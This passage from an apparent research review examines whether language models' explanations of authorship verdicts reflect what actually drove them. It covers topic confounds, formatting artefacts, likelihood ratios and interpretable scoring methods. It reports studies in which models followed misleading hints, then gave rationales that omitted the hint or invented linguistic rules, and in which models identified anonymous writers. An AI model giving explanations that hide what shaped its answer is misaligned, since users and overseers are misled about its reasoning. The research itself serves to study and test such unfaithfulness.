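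When Opus made the argument about dates for texts with human ideas and AI prose, it identified the prose correctly only 35.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% overall. The dates themselves don't seem to explain this low accuracy, because 74 of the 190 documents in the replacement test were of this kind, and changing their years made almost no difference. Opus may have cited dates mainly when it was already likely to answer "human" for other reasons. Many of these texts were human documents that an AI had edited, some very lightly, so they could easily seem human with or without an old date.

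### When models agree on the evidence but not on its weight

When Desai and colleagues compared explanations from Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, they also looked at what each model called decisive. Their measure of the overlap in observations between two explanations, A and B, is:

evidence F1 = 2 × shared points ÷ (2 × shared points + points only in A + points only in B)

For example, if two explanations share four points and each has one more of its own, the overlap is 8 ÷ 10 = 0.8. The researchers calculated a similar score for the factors that each model called decisive:

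decisive F1 = 2 × shared decisive factors ÷ (decisive factors in A + decisive factors in B)

If each explanation names two decisive factors and they have one in common, this score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5.

The models gave the same verdict at least 96% of the time and largely cited the same evidence, but they agreed much less on which factors were decisive. Depending on the pair of models, the evidence about ideas overlapped by 0.85 to 0.92, but the decisive factors overlapped by only 0.54 to 0.64. For prose, the decisive factors overlapped by 0.63 to 0.68, again less than the evidence as a whole.

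This could mean that the models weigh evidence differently, or that they detect much the same features and pick a decisive one more or less arbitrarily when they write the explanation. Agreement scores can't separate these possibilities, and even perfect agreement wouldn't prove faithfulness, since models trained on similar text may have learned to favor the same kinds of reasons. If Opus names one feature as decisive and Sol names another, a tester could get better evidence by editing each feature and checking whether each model responds more to the one it named.

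### Changing the rationale or the training data

All of these interventions change what the model reads, but a tester can also change what it writes. *VeriSpoof* (2026), which describes a system for detecting fake audio, notes that a model can decide from the recording and simply write a rationale to match. To test for this, the researchers edit a statement in the rationale and have the model decide again. If the verdict depends on the evidence in the rationale, inserting "no synthesized segment" should make the verdict "genuine", and editing a statement that isn't evidence either way should leave it unchanged.

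A similar test is possible with CAVE, because it writes its eight entries before its score and verdict. A tester could change the label for punctuation from YES to NO, add a matching explanation, and let CAVE continue. If the score fell, that would show that the written analysis has some influence on the verdict. The test wouldn't work on InstructAV, which gives its verdict first. Even with CAVE, it wouldn't show whether the original entry came from the texts, because CAVE might have written that both texts use brackets without finding any.

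*VeriSpoof* also trains for this dependence. In 20% of the training examples with rationales, it reverses the statement about where the fake segment is and trains the model only on the decision that should follow. In authorship verification, such training could make rationales more faithful but also make their errors more harmful. For example, if CAVE's verdict strictly followed its analysis, an invented bracket could determine the verdict.

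Ramnath and colleagues retrained CAVE without its punctuation category because most of the entries in that category were undecided. Accuracy fell, but the drop doesn't show whether any single rationale was faithful. The retrained model is a different model, and it can still use the punctuation in both texts even though its rationales no longer cover it. Accuracy also measures only how many verdicts are right, so the same drop could occur if punctuation was crucial for a few pairs and irrelevant to the rest. To find out whether punctuation influenced the verdict on a particular pair, a tester would have to edit that pair's punctuation and leave CAVE unchanged.

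### Why verification is hard to test

It is hard to change one feature of style without changing others. Replacing "grin and bear it" with "put up with it" removes a vivid idiom but also changes the vocabulary and perhaps the tone. Making the whole train text cheerful would alter nearly every sentence, and probably the topic too, since few people write cheerfully about late trains. Matton and colleagues assume each concept can change on its own, but acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated. Karvonen and colleagues use AI judges to filter out edits that change several things at once.

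Using a language model to write the edits creates another problem. GPT-4o's own phrasing probably has little effect on the diagnosis when it rewrites a medical question, but in authorship verification the phrasing is part of the evidence. If GPT-4o rewrites one of two blog posts, the post may sound less like its author regardless of which feature GPT-4o was supposed to change. A simple search and replace avoids this for punctuation. To test tone or idioms, the tester could also have GPT-4o reword the post while keeping the feature in question, and then compare the effects of the two rewrites.

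Removing one feature at a time can miss real effects when the evidence is redundant. Suppose that the probability of "same author" is 0.90 when two texts share both an idiom and a rare misspelling, 0.88 when they share only one of these, and 0.40 when they share neither. Removing either feature alone lowers the probability by only 0.02, so both look irrelevant, but removing them together lowers it by 0.50. A rationale that cited the idiom would do badly in a test of single edits, although the idiom was one of two reasons for the verdict. Zhou and colleagues deliberately accept this consequence by defining information as not influential if it supports an answer the model would have given anyway. In authorship, where many small habits may support the same verdict, testers would need to edit features both singly and in combination, which means 15 possible edits for four features and 255 for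 eight.

The verdict may also change when the same test is simply rerun. With DeepSeek, changing the years altered 22 verdicts about prose, but rerunning the test unchanged altered 15. If a model answers "same author" 80% of the time, the share of those answers will typically differ by about 0.08 between two sets of 50 runs by chance. The drop of 0.25 for idioms in the beekeeping example would stand out from this noise, but the drop of 0.02 for punctuation would not. To distinguish 0.02 from zero with reasonable confidence, a tester would need more than 3,000 runs of each version. Reading the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly, as Kiefer and colleagues did with Gemma, avoids most of this sampling. It is less useful when a model reasons first, because the probabilities then depend on the reasoning it produced in that run.

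Zeng and colleagues avoid part of the problem by feeding measured features directly into the similarity score. Free-text rationales don't allow this, so their effect on the verdict has to be tested, but cost is no longer much of an obstacle. Karvonen and colleagues put the cost of a complete investigation of 5 to 15 experiments at about one to two dollars.

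## What influences the verdict besides writing style?

Besides style, a verdict can depend on what the texts are about, on marks that software has left in them, or on whether the model recognises the writer. A tester who chooses edits based on a stylistic explanation will change only style, and so won't test these other influences.

### Subject matter

CAVE sometimes gives the topic as a reason for its verdict. In one entry it contrasts a text about technology and personal preference with one about societal issues and personal identity, and answers NO. Ramnath and colleagues list this as a common error. CAVE also treats a shared topic as a sign that one author wrote both texts.

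Topic can still be evidence. If two anonymous posts discuss the same obscure breed of bee, they are more likely to have the same author. But a reader needs to know when a verdict rests on topic, because if the suspects are colleagues writing about the same workplace dispute, only style could tell them apart.

It isn't always clear whether a word choice reflects style or content. A writer who often uses "allegedly" may have a verbal habit or may write about crime. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) describes the separation of style from content as an open question and notes that topic helps to predict the author in some collections.

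CAVE's form has a catch-all heading, "any other relevant aspect", where the model can mention topic. Other prompts, including LIP, instruct the model to ignore topic. A model that follows this instruction will give a rationale about style, but so may a model that uses topic anyway, since it has no permitted place to mention it. A reader therefore can't tell from the rationale alone whether topic influenced the verdict.

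In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of instruction on the related task of identifying a writer's native language from an essay in English. They used 440 essays from the TOEFL English exam and 400 from a website for learners, all by native speakers of French, German, Italian or Spanish. The prompt told the model to act as a forensic linguist, look at spelling, word choice and grammar, and disregard names, places and cultural references.

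The researchers then added a hint to the end of each essay. Some were signatures, such as a Spanish name with the address of a language school in Madrid. Others were stereotypes, such as a remark about drinking espresso standing at the bar. A hint could match the writer's native language or point to a different one. They left the essay itself unchanged, so the linguistic evidence stayed the same.

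They also tried two remedies. One replaced the names of people, places and organisations with a "redacted" marker. The other split the work: three specialist prompts listed only errors of syntax, vocabulary or idiom, and a final prompt named the language from those lists. These are the F1 scores, as percentages, for Llama-3.3-70B on the exam essays, where guessing would give about 25:

| Hint added to the essay | Whole text | Names redacted | Work split among specialists |
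|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.5 | 96.4 | 73.7 |
| Signature, correct language | 100.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |
| Stereotype, correct language | 99.8 | 99.9 | 74.0 |
| Signature, wrong language | 24.6 | 95.6 | 73.2 |
| Stereotype, wrong language | 31.0 | 28.3 | 73.1 |

A single misleading remark about coffee or siestas overrode the linguistic evidence in an entire essay, even though the models were told to ignore the remark. Kimi-K2's score fell from 93.9 to 23.0 with a misleading signature and to 20.1 with a misleading stereotype. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B fell from 72.7 to 13.6 with the signature and to 50.5 with the stereotype. Three of these four reduced scores are below 25, which suggests that the models were following the hint rather than guessing.

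Uluslu and colleagues inspected the explanations and found that the models consistently failed to acknowledge the hint. The models often invented linguistic rules or gave reasons that had nothing to do with the essay. The researchers don't report how many explanations they read. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from mentioning the signature, because doing so would have meant admitting that they had used forbidden evidence. Authorship prompts that forbid using topic as evidence put models in the same situation.

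The hints were more obvious than an ordinary difference in topic, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect may not carry over to authorship verification today. But the study does show why good accuracy on ordinary texts is weak evidence that a model is using style. A German-speaking learner who makes mistakes typical of German speakers may also mention the *Abitur*, the German school-leaving exam, and a model can identify the learner's native language from either. Similarly, if a blogger writes about bees in a distinctive style, a verification model can reach the right verdict from the topic or the style.

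Redaction removed the signatures but left the stereotypes, which contain few names. Splitting the work between specialists that list errors and a final prompt made the scores much steadier, but lowered accuracy on unaltered essays by more than 20 points. Content still had some influence. On the learners' website essays, a stereotype that matched the native language raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 62.2 to 71.6, and a misleading one lowered it to 58.3. The final prompt was supposed to include only the lists of errors, although the published version has a slot for a text. The specialists read the whole essay, so the stereotype may also have affected which errors they listed.

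### Marks left by software

CAVE's rationales treated the misplaced double quotation marks in the fan fiction as a habit two writers shared. They did the same with "urlLink", apparently the blogging platform's marker for a link.

Typing a quotation mark for an apostrophe, as in it"s, is not evidence for or against shared authorship if every text in the collection does it. Every pair then shares the fault, whoever wrote the texts, so the probability of sharing it is 1 for both same-author and different-author pairs, and the ratio of the two is 1. Ramnath and colleagues' annotators noticed the pattern because they read many documents. CAVE and GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in isolation, which makes it understandable that they counted the quotation marks as evidence. Very few people type it"s, so two texts that both do so seem to share a rare habit.

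"urlLink" is a less clear case because only some of the posts contain it. The platform supplied the word, but the blogger chose to add a link. If some bloggers link constantly and others never do, a shared "urlLink" could be weak evidence of common authorship. A correct rationale would then be that both writers add links, not that both use an unusual term.

CAVE learned from GPT-4-Turbo's replies. GPT-4-Turbo processed one pair at a time and was never given the correct answers. If it counted the quotation marks as a similarity, CAVE learned to do so as well. Training on the correct verdicts could have taught CAVE to disregard the marks, because they occur in both same-author and different-author pairs.

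Here the rationale does mention the quotation marks, which may have influenced the verdict, but it attributes them to the wrong source. No published test has corrected the quotation marks and rerun CAVE, so it is unknown whether they changed any verdicts. If they did, they would have pushed every fan-fiction pair towards "same author".

Outside a benchmark, the same fault could instead make one writer look like two. If an investigator compared a passage from the fan-fiction collection with an email by the same person, only the passage would have the strange apostrophes. Phones and word processors create similar differences when one turns straight quotation marks into curly ones and the other doesn't.

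Newer models can sometimes identify such marks without seeing the whole collection. Desai and colleagues sorted models' explanations of who wrote a peer review by the kinds of evidence they mention. One kind is wording that comes from a standard review form and not from the reviewer. A model can know from its training what a review form looks like, but it has less information about a fault peculiar to one dataset.

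Formatting can also be good evidence. When Claude Fable 5.2 correctly attributed a story to Gemini 3 Flash, it cited a mixture of curly and straight apostrophes. It wrote that the stylistic habits could fit several models but that the formatting was "much more specific to Gemini". It thus explicitly ranked formatting above style, which CAVE's form does not allow a model to do.

### Recognising the author

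In April 2026, the journalist Kelsey Piper pasted unpublished drafts into Claude Opus 4.7 and asked who had written them. Her article *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* reports that Claude named her, even from school-age writing and from genres in which she had never published. Stevens (2026), a much less prominent writer, repeated the experiment in *Claude knows who you are*. Claude said it did not know who Stevens was, but reliably named Stevens from a piece of writing. The two answers are compatible because Stevens had hidden the account name, so Claude had nothing to go on until it saw the text.

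In their largest test, Desai and colleagues used 15,136 reviews that 3,342 people wrote for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. The conference never published the reviews or the reviewers' identities, so the models couldn't have memorised who wrote what. Given one review and no list of candidates, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 55.5% of the time, Claude Opus 5.5 48.8% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%. Their evidence concerns attribution from one text, so applying it to comparisons of two texts is an inference.

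The models' success depended heavily on who the writer was. Given only names or usernames, the models rated their familiarity with each person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified 76% of the ICML reviews by people it rated 3 and none of those by people it rated 0. On the other kinds of text, including stories and Reddit comments, Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the writer of 58% to 61% of texts by people they rated 3, and of 1% to 4% by people they rated 0. One model's ratings also predicted the other's accuracy, so the ratings probably reflect how much of someone's writing is online, and not just what one model memorized.

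Reviewers are easier to identify when they cite their own work. Of 1,559 published peer reviews, 106 contained such a citation. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 80% of these and 17% of the rest. Reviews with self-citations made up only about a quarter of its correct answers because there were so few of them.

A model may also know who works on a subject. To measure this, Desai and colleagues took 34 recent papers on computational linguistics that an AI detector had labelled human. They gave Opus 5.5 different amounts of information about each paper and counted an answer as correct if it named any of the authors:

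| Information given | Question | Papers with an author named |
|---|---|---|
| Five topic keywords | Who works on this? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this? | 53% |
| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

The researchers conclude that naming a paper's authors requires the full text, not just the topic. But the 23-point gap between the abstract and the full text doesn't measure how much style contributes. The gap is only eight papers, and the question changed along with the text. The body of a paper also contains much more subject matter than the abstract, as well as citations, which the researchers left in, and the abstract is already a sample of the authors' prose.

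To separate style from content more directly, Desai and colleagues had Argon reword texts to hide the author's style while keeping the meaning. Opus 5.5's accuracy on papers fell only from 34.7% to 31.4%, so its attributions probably relied mostly on content. On private reviews by six researchers, the same rewording reduced its accuracy from 41.2% to about 15.6%. Wording seems to have mattered much more for the reviews, unless the rewording also removed some of their content.

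When asked for a name, models do cite content. Fable 5.2 identified Caspar Kaiser as the author of a review partly from the phrase "primarily a wellbeing researcher" and a specialist point about economic growth and wellbeing. It also mentioned British spelling and slightly non-native syntax. Across the ICML reviews, its answers were more often right when its explanations mentioned technical reasoning or earlier research, and less often right when they mentioned the review's structure (correlation −0.36).

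However, the explanations seldom include the model's knowledge of the person. Desai and colleagues examined 20,000 explanations by four other models, containing nearly 108,000 observations. They found only 8,448 factual claims that someone could check outside the review, fewer than one for every two explanations. Most observations described the review or speculated about the reviewer. Naming a text's author requires some knowledge of that person, so the explanations must have left out much of what led to the answer.

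### How a stylistic rationale could follow recognition

Fable 5.2 named Joyce Carol Oates as the author of a story that came out after its training data ended. It cited sentence fragments without subjects, sentences beginning with "For", and the combination of this syntax with the theme. A model using CAVE's form to compare that story with another by Oates could recognise her in both, decide on "same author", and then fill in the headings with habits it associates with her.

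Such a rationale might be grounded, consistent and even diagnostic, but it would not mention Oates, because none of the eight headings covers whether the model recognizes the writer. In verification, the answer is only "same author", which, unlike an answer in attribution, does not show that the model has connected the text with a person. A reader could easily assume that the model would do equally well with two texts by unknown students.

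Models sometimes recognise writers without being asked. Moëll (2026), in *What is Good?*, had DeepSeek R1 rate the quality of 30 texts. Its reasoning named the author or the work for six, all by well-known writers. For one, the reasoning included "I recognize this as Orwell's work immediately". The requested ratings had no field for an author, so the recognition might have gone unnoticed if the reasoning had been hidden.

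The effect of recognition on the ratings is harder to establish. The four literary passages from recognised works averaged 9.5 out of 10, and the fifth received an 8. Moëll then wrote imitations of the five authors with new characters and settings. Over five runs, the originals averaged 9.3 and the imitations 7.8. But as Moëll points out, an imitation of Toni Morrison is likely to be worse than her own writing, so the gap can't be attributed to recognition alone. Verification has a similar problem, because established writers may have more distinctive styles, which could help a model do better on them.

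If models also recognise writers while comparing texts, the effect could be large. If Fable 5.2 had a 55.5% chance of recognising the writer of each ICML review, it would recognise the writer from both texts in 31% of same-author pairs. The real figure would be higher, because its successes are concentrated on familiar reviewers. Recognising the writer of just one text could also help, since the model could compare the other text with what it has learned about that person.

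None of this proves that stylistic rationales conceal recognition, because the link between familiarity and accuracy has at least two possible explanations. The model may recognise the writer by subject matter and add the stylistic reasons afterwards. Or it may recognise Oates from the fragments and the sentences beginning with "For", in which case the rationale omits the recognition but still reports features that mattered.

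Some evidence suggests that models have learned the writing styles of people they rate as familiar. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 imitate Reddit users, given only a username and a forum, and then name the author of each imitation. It named the intended user at least once for 74 of the 166 accounts that it both rated as familiar and had identified from real comments. It never named the intended user for the 149 accounts that met neither condition. However, the imitations may have reproduced users' favourite subjects as well as their style.

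Recognition of the writers probably had little influence on the CAVE experiments. GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy was between 52% and 74%, and it would probably have been higher if the model had often recognized them. Some recognition was possible because the film reviews, blogs and fan fiction were public long before the tests and may have been in the models' training data. Recognition is a greater concern with current models and with writers who have a large public record.

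### Ruling these influences out

An experimenter can test whether topic influences the verdict by pairing texts by one author on different subjects and texts by different authors on the same subject. A model that relied on topic alone would get every pair wrong. The difference between a model's accuracy on these pairs and on ordinary ones indicates how much topic matters. The texts meant to share a subject have to match closely, because even two posts in the same cookery forum may be about different things, such as a wedding cake and a broken oven.

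Another approach is to mask the words that carry the topic. *When Writing Style Drifts* (2026), a benchmark for verification across changes of genre and period, cites POSNoise, a method designed to counter topic bias. POSNoise keeps function words and replaces most content words with symbols for their parts of speech. This hides topic words, but also many idioms and unusual words that could legitimately appear in a rationale. Matched pairs are better suited to testing explanations because they leave the texts intact.

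Formatting is easier to control, provided the experimenter cleans the whole collection in the same way. This would mean restoring the apostrophes in the fan fiction and deleting "urlLink" from the blogs, because a neutral placeholder would still reveal which writers add links. Desai and colleagues removed bylines and form checklists, and replaced web addresses in papers with placeholders. Too much cleaning destroys evidence, since a writer may choose curly quotation marks or misspell a name that redaction removes. It is therefore best to run the model on both the original and cleaned texts and count the verdicts that change, as Desai and colleagues did with dates.

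To rule out recognition, an experimenter needs writers the model doesn't know, as most students would be. New texts by familiar writers aren't enough, because Fable 5.2 knew Oates's writing well enough to identify a story it had never seen. Asking the model to rate the writers' names helps, but misses some people. More than half of the Reddit comments that Argon attributed correctly were by users whose names it had rated below 1.5. The experimenter should also ask the model, in a separate session, to name the author of each text, and set aside the texts it gets right.

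The software around a model can also reveal the writer's identity. In one early run by Desai and colleagues, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had access to the account holder's email address and quoted it when attributing a text the account holder had written. They ran most of their later tests through a direct connection to the models that carried no personal details. Anyone who tests a model on their own unpublished writing needs the same precaution.

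## Can explanations be built from features that separate authors?

A model that ignores the topic and has never heard of the writers can still give poor reasons, because most people may share the habits it cites. Forensic scientists call the ratio that measures how diagnostic a feature is the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(evidence | same author) ÷ P(evidence | different authors)

A likelihood ratio above 1 favours a common author, a ratio below 1 favours different authors, and a ratio of 1 favours neither. *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification* (Barlow, Nini and Manino, 2026) describes the ratio as firmly established in DNA analysis but still at an early stage of use on texts.

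Suppose some writers have a habit that appears in 90% of their texts and never in anyone else's. Call the share of writers with the habit *p*. If one person wrote two texts, the probability that both show the habit is *p* × 0.9². If two people wrote them, both people must have the habit, so the probability is *p*² × 0.9². The first probability is 1 ÷ *p* times the second. A match on a habit that 90% of writers have is therefore only 1.11 times as likely if one person wrote both texts, which is very weak evidence of shared authorship, while a match on a habit that 2% have is 50 times as likely.

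The same assumptions also give ratios for texts that don't match and for texts that both lack the habit:

| Outcome | 90% of writers have the habit | 2% of writers have the habit |
|---|---|---|
| Both texts show it | 1.11 | 50 |
| Only one text shows it | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| Neither text shows it | 3.02 | 1.02 |

A shared absence is informative only if most texts have the missing feature. CAVE's argument that the label should be YES because neither text uses acronyms doesn't meet this condition, since many texts have no need for them. If half of all writers use acronyms, each in 30% of their texts, two texts by the same author are only 1.03 times as likely to both lack acronyms as two texts by different authors.

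Even a ratio of 50 may not be enough to identify an author. If any of 1,000 people could have written an anonymous text, the odds on one suspect start at 1 to 999, and a ratio of 50 raises the probability to only about 5%. A second, independent habit with the same ratio raises it to 71%, because the ratios of independent habits multiply. But habits of style are often not independent. A writer with a casual tone will probably also use contractions and short sentences, so a rationale that lists all three may contain little more than one piece of evidence.

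The ratio also depends on the comparison population. "Lol", for example, is rare in court filings but common in chat. A model given only two texts has to estimate how common a feature is from what it learned in training.

### Habits that writers don't notice

According to *CHiPS* (2026), a study of Romanian texts, strong attribution systems often rely on features that are easy to extract and hard for a writer to control. One example is character frequencies, which reflect spelling conventions, spacing, punctuation and recurring parts of words. Rationales tend to cite more noticeable features, such as tone and idioms. These can also help identify an author, but rationales often describe them too broadly. Many pairs of texts both use idioms, for example, but few both use "grin and bear it". CAVE's form has one label for the whole category, so it doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of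 similarity.

Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024) provide evidence in *Grammar as a Behavioral Biometric* that unremarkable words separate authors better than striking ones. They ran their verification method on 12 collections, once with the original texts and once with the content words masked by POSNoise. Masking improved accuracy on every collection, by between 0.5 and 8 percentage points. At least for this method, including the kinds of words that rationales quote most often lowered accuracy.

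Counts of small units can still reflect a text's topic. Nini and colleagues give the example of the four characters "f th", which occur in "of the" and "if the" but also in "grief therapy". A system that counts them may match two texts because both are about grief therapy. In addition, few readers could assess the explanation "both texts often contain 'f th'".

A feature can also separate authors in one setting and fail in another. *When Writing Style Drifts* measured more than 4,000 stylistic features in forum posts, reviews and stories from a German fan-fiction site, and found that different features stay stable for different pairs of genres. The verification systems' F1 score also fell by as much as 0.21 as the time between the two texts grew. An investigator comparing a recent email with a ten-year-old story therefore can't rely on ratios estimated from emails written in the same month.

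A language model that has to justify "same author" can search two texts for anything they share. It will usually find something, and its rationale won't include the number of features that didn't match. Testing many words for a link to an author creates a similar problem, because without a correction, about 50 of every 1,000 irrelevant words would pass a test at the usual 5% level. *From Genes to Tokens* (Pronin and Kazartsev, 2026) tests each word's association with an author and then corrects for the number of tests, a method borrowed from genetics, where researchers test very many genetic variants for a link to a trait.

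### A score that divides into words

Nini and colleagues' method, LambdaG, compares the grammar of a disputed text with that of a candidate author and with that of other people. It first masks the content words. It then builds a simple statistical model of the candidate's grammar, which predicts each word or punctuation mark from the ones before it, and 100 similar models from random samples of other people's sentences. Each word or mark in the disputed text receives a value:

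λ = average over the 100 reference models of log [P(word | preceding words; candidate) ÷ P(word | preceding words; others)]

The sum of these values is the score for the text. Suppose that the candidate's model gives "be" a probability of 0.30 after "enough to", and the other models give it 0.05. Its value is log 6, or about 1.79. If the candidate's model gives "the" a probability of 0.40 after "of" and the others give it 0.38, its value is only 0.05. The background corpus removes most of the weight from phrases that everyone uses. (These figures are invented.)

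A program can then colour each word by its value, and the coloured text is the explanation. The values add up exactly to the score, so the explanation includes everything that affected the score and nothing that didn't. This makes it faithful by construction, but it isn't very persuasive, and a juror might well prefer to hear about a wry tone. Nini and colleagues found that the identifying sequences were often dull, such as "enough to be" followed by an adverb and a verb, and they suspect that writers use these sequences without knowing it.

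LambdaG is transparent and still performed well against seven established methods, ranking first on 7 of the 12 collections and second on 4. Its accuracy ranged from 70.5% on news articles to 95.5% on chat logs. LUAR, a neural network trained to recognise authors, was clearly better on film reviews and news when it read the original texts, but it could then also use their topics.

LambdaG's raw scores exaggerate the strength of the evidence. Researchers measure this with C<sub>llr</sub>, for which 1 means that a system's likelihood ratios are uninformative and anything higher means that they are misleading. The raw scores had C<sub>llr</sub> values between 1.6 and 18.0. Calibration, which shifts and rescales the scores using pairs of texts whose authorship is known, lowered these values to between 0.25 and 0.89. Before calibration, an analyst can say which words counted most but not how strong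 the evidence is.

Barlow and colleagues point out that calibration data should resemble the case, and that comparable texts may be hard to find if the case concerns a threatening letter. They propose a correction to LambdaG's scores that needs no separate calibration data, and it did better than standard calibration in about 45% of their tests. LUAR's similarity scores also don't measure the strength of the evidence without calibration, even though a score of 0.8 indicates greater similarity than 0.6.

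### Residualized similarity

Zeng and colleagues' system, residualized similarity, tries to combine readable features with the accuracy of a neural network. The readable part is Gram2vec, which Zeng, Sclafani and Rambow (2024), in *Gram2Vec*, describe as a way to represent a document by the relative frequencies of its grammatical features. The system works as follows:

1. Gram2vec measures more than 600 features in each text, such as the frequency of "when", of commas and of passive sentences.
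2. A program converts each frequency into a z-score, using the other documents in the collection as the background corpus.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity of the two lists of z-scores, *a* and *b*: s = Σa<sub>i</sub>b<sub>i</sub> ÷ (√Σa<sub>i</sub>² × √Σb<sub>i</sub>²). The result lies between −1 and 1, and is high if the texts depart from the norm in the same ways.
4. A neural network predicts a correction, *r*. In training, the right answer *y* is 1 for the same author and −1 for different authors, and the network learns to predict the error, y − s.
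5. The final score is s + r. If it exceeds a threshold, the verdict is "same author".

The network receives the Gram2vec figures as well as its own representation of the texts. Zeng and colleagues trained it on about 50,000 pairs per collection and tested it on about 10,000. They report AUC, the probability that a random same-author pair scores higher than a random different-author pair. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

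| Collection | Gram2vec alone | LUAR alone | Gram2vec corrected by LUAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| Fan fiction | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Pikabu comments (Russian) | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

The combined system is far better than Gram2vec and usually slightly worse than the neural network alone. Zeng and colleagues tried seven networks on the three English collections and one network on the Russian collection. The combined system's AUC was 0.01 to 0.05 lower than the network's in 17 of these 22 comparisons.

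To show how far a particular verdict depends on readable features, they calculate an interpretability confidence. For a "same author" verdict, it is:

(1 + s) ÷ (1 + s + |r|)

For "different authors", it is:

(1 − s) ÷ (1 − s + |r|)

Gram2vec's contribution is thus its distance from the score that would most strongly oppose the verdict.

Zeng and colleagues work through two pairs of fan-fiction passages, with a threshold of 0.5. In the first pair, one passage describes a dying Jedi and the other a clan under attack by rats. Gram2vec gives a similarity of 0.09 and the network adds 0.29. The total of 0.38 is below the threshold, so the verdict is "different authors", which is correct. The interpretability confidence is 0.91 ÷ (0.91 + 0.29) = 0.76.

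The passages in the second pair have the same author, but Gram2vec gives them a similarity of only 0.20. The network adds 0.82, which raises the total to 1.02 and changes the prediction from different authors to the same author. The interpretability confidence is 1.20 ÷ (1.20 + 0.82) = 0.59, which Zeng and colleagues call moderately high.

### How much of the verdict comes from the features?

In the second example, the system's output would have been "different authors" without the network, so the opaque correction was decisive by the standard of an intervention test. The measure still attributes most of the score to Gram2vec because it counts up from −1. A Gram2vec similarity of zero, which indicates neither resemblance nor difference, therefore counts as a contribution of 1.

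Suppose we replaced Gram2vec with a program that gives every pair a similarity of zero, and the network then got every pair right with corrections of 1 and −1. The features would contribute nothing, but the interpretability confidence would be 0.5 for every pair. With smaller corrections of 0.54, still enough to pass the threshold, it would be 0.65. That is also the average that Zeng and colleagues report for Reddit. They take it as a sign that the system keeps a useful amount of interpretability, but the average alone can't support that conclusion.

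The measure also doesn't depend on the direction of the correction. In the first example, the confidence would have been 0.76 whether the network added 0.29 or subtracted it. The network raised the score when it should have lowered it, so the verdict was correct despite the network's correction.

A more basic difficulty is that the network learns to predict the error in Gram2vec's similarity score. If it did this perfectly, the final score would be s + (y − s) = y, whatever Gram2vec had measured. Adding commas to one passage would change the similarity s, but the correction would cancel that change. The real network is imperfect, so the features probably have some influence on the final score, but better training would reduce it.

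Zeng and colleagues replaced Gram2vec with ELFEN, another program that measures readable features, and the combined system's AUC on Reddit was 0.80 with either. They count this as a success for the technique, but it also means that two systems with nearly the same accuracy could explain the same verdict by different features. Gram2vec's measurements do carry useful information, because the AUC fell to 0.73 when the network was given only its own representation of the texts. But some of that information reaches the verdict through the correction, which a reader can't trace.

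The list of features that a user sees is another step away from the calculation. For a "different authors" verdict, the system shows the five features whose z-scores differ most. For "same author", it ranks them by |a| + |b| − |a − b|. This is twice the smaller z-score, ignoring its sign, if both texts depart from the norm in the same direction, and zero if they depart in opposite directions. These are the lists for the two examples:

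| Verdict | Feature | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different authors | The word "further" | −0.1 | 5.3 |
| | Adjective before a proper noun | 3.8 | −0.3 |
| | Punctuation before a determiner | 3.4 | −0.4 |
| | Indefinite forms such as "a" | 2.4 | −0.4 |
| | The word "when" | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Same author | Preposition before punctuation | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| | Passive sentence | 2.7 | 4.6 |
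| | Subject of a passive verb | 2.2 | 3.8 |
| | Preposition before a verb | 2.9 | 2.1 |
| | Comma | −1.7 | −1.7 |

Cosine similarity multiplies the two z-scores, so "further" adds only −0.1 × 5.3 = −0.53 to the sum. A feature at 2 in one text and −2 in the other would add −4 but come below "further" in the displayed ranking. The extreme value for "further" also increases the length of the second text's z-score vector, which pulls the similarity towards zero. The similarity formula gives each feature's exact contribution to the sum, but the displayed ranking is calculated differently.

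The same-author list includes both passive sentences and passive subjects, but these are one piece of evidence, since nearly every passive sentence has a passive subject. The list also contains only similarities, although Gram2vec, using all 600 features, classified the passages as having different authors. Mikros discusses a hypothesis that authors differ in their overall pattern of departures from the norm rather than in the size of individual ones. If that is right, the five largest values may not separate two writers.

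Measuring a feature also doesn't guarantee that it reflects the writer. The adjectives before proper nouns include "vengeful Sith" and "fallen Master", which reflect the *Star Wars* subject matter as much as the author's grammar. "When" occurs twice in the passage about the rats, but "further", the top feature, doesn't occur in the printed passage, perhaps because Gram2vec measured a longer version. The background corpus helps with faults that affect a whole collection equally, because a feature at its usual frequency has a z-score of zero, but not with faults that affect only some texts.

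Zeng and colleagues claim that the features they present contributed to the score and that they can quantify how much, but they don't claim to have built a complete system for explaining verdicts. The similarity is part of the sum, and anyone can recalculate it. To find out whether a feature changed the verdict, a tester would have to edit the feature and record how both the similarity and the correction change.

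### Must a language model's reasons be unfaithful?

Zeng and colleagues claim that nobody can explain a language model's predictions faithfully, and they apply this claim even to work that only asks a model to list a text's stylistic features. The model generates the list as it generates any other text, so no fixed procedure connects a feature such as "formal tone" to particular words, and the list doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

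This is a good argument that nothing guarantees faithfulness, but the reasons may still sometimes be true. In the intervention tests on other tasks, models often didn't mention a hint or a user's suggestion that had changed their answer. But the explanations that Matton and colleagues tested contained some information about what had influenced the answers, and Zhou and colleagues trained models to give more accurate reports.

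The claim is therefore too strong for language models in general, and it is still untested for verification. Residualized similarity doesn't fully avoid the problem either, because its guarantee covers the Gram2vec score but not the network's correction, even when the correction reverses the verdict.

### Describing a neural model in words

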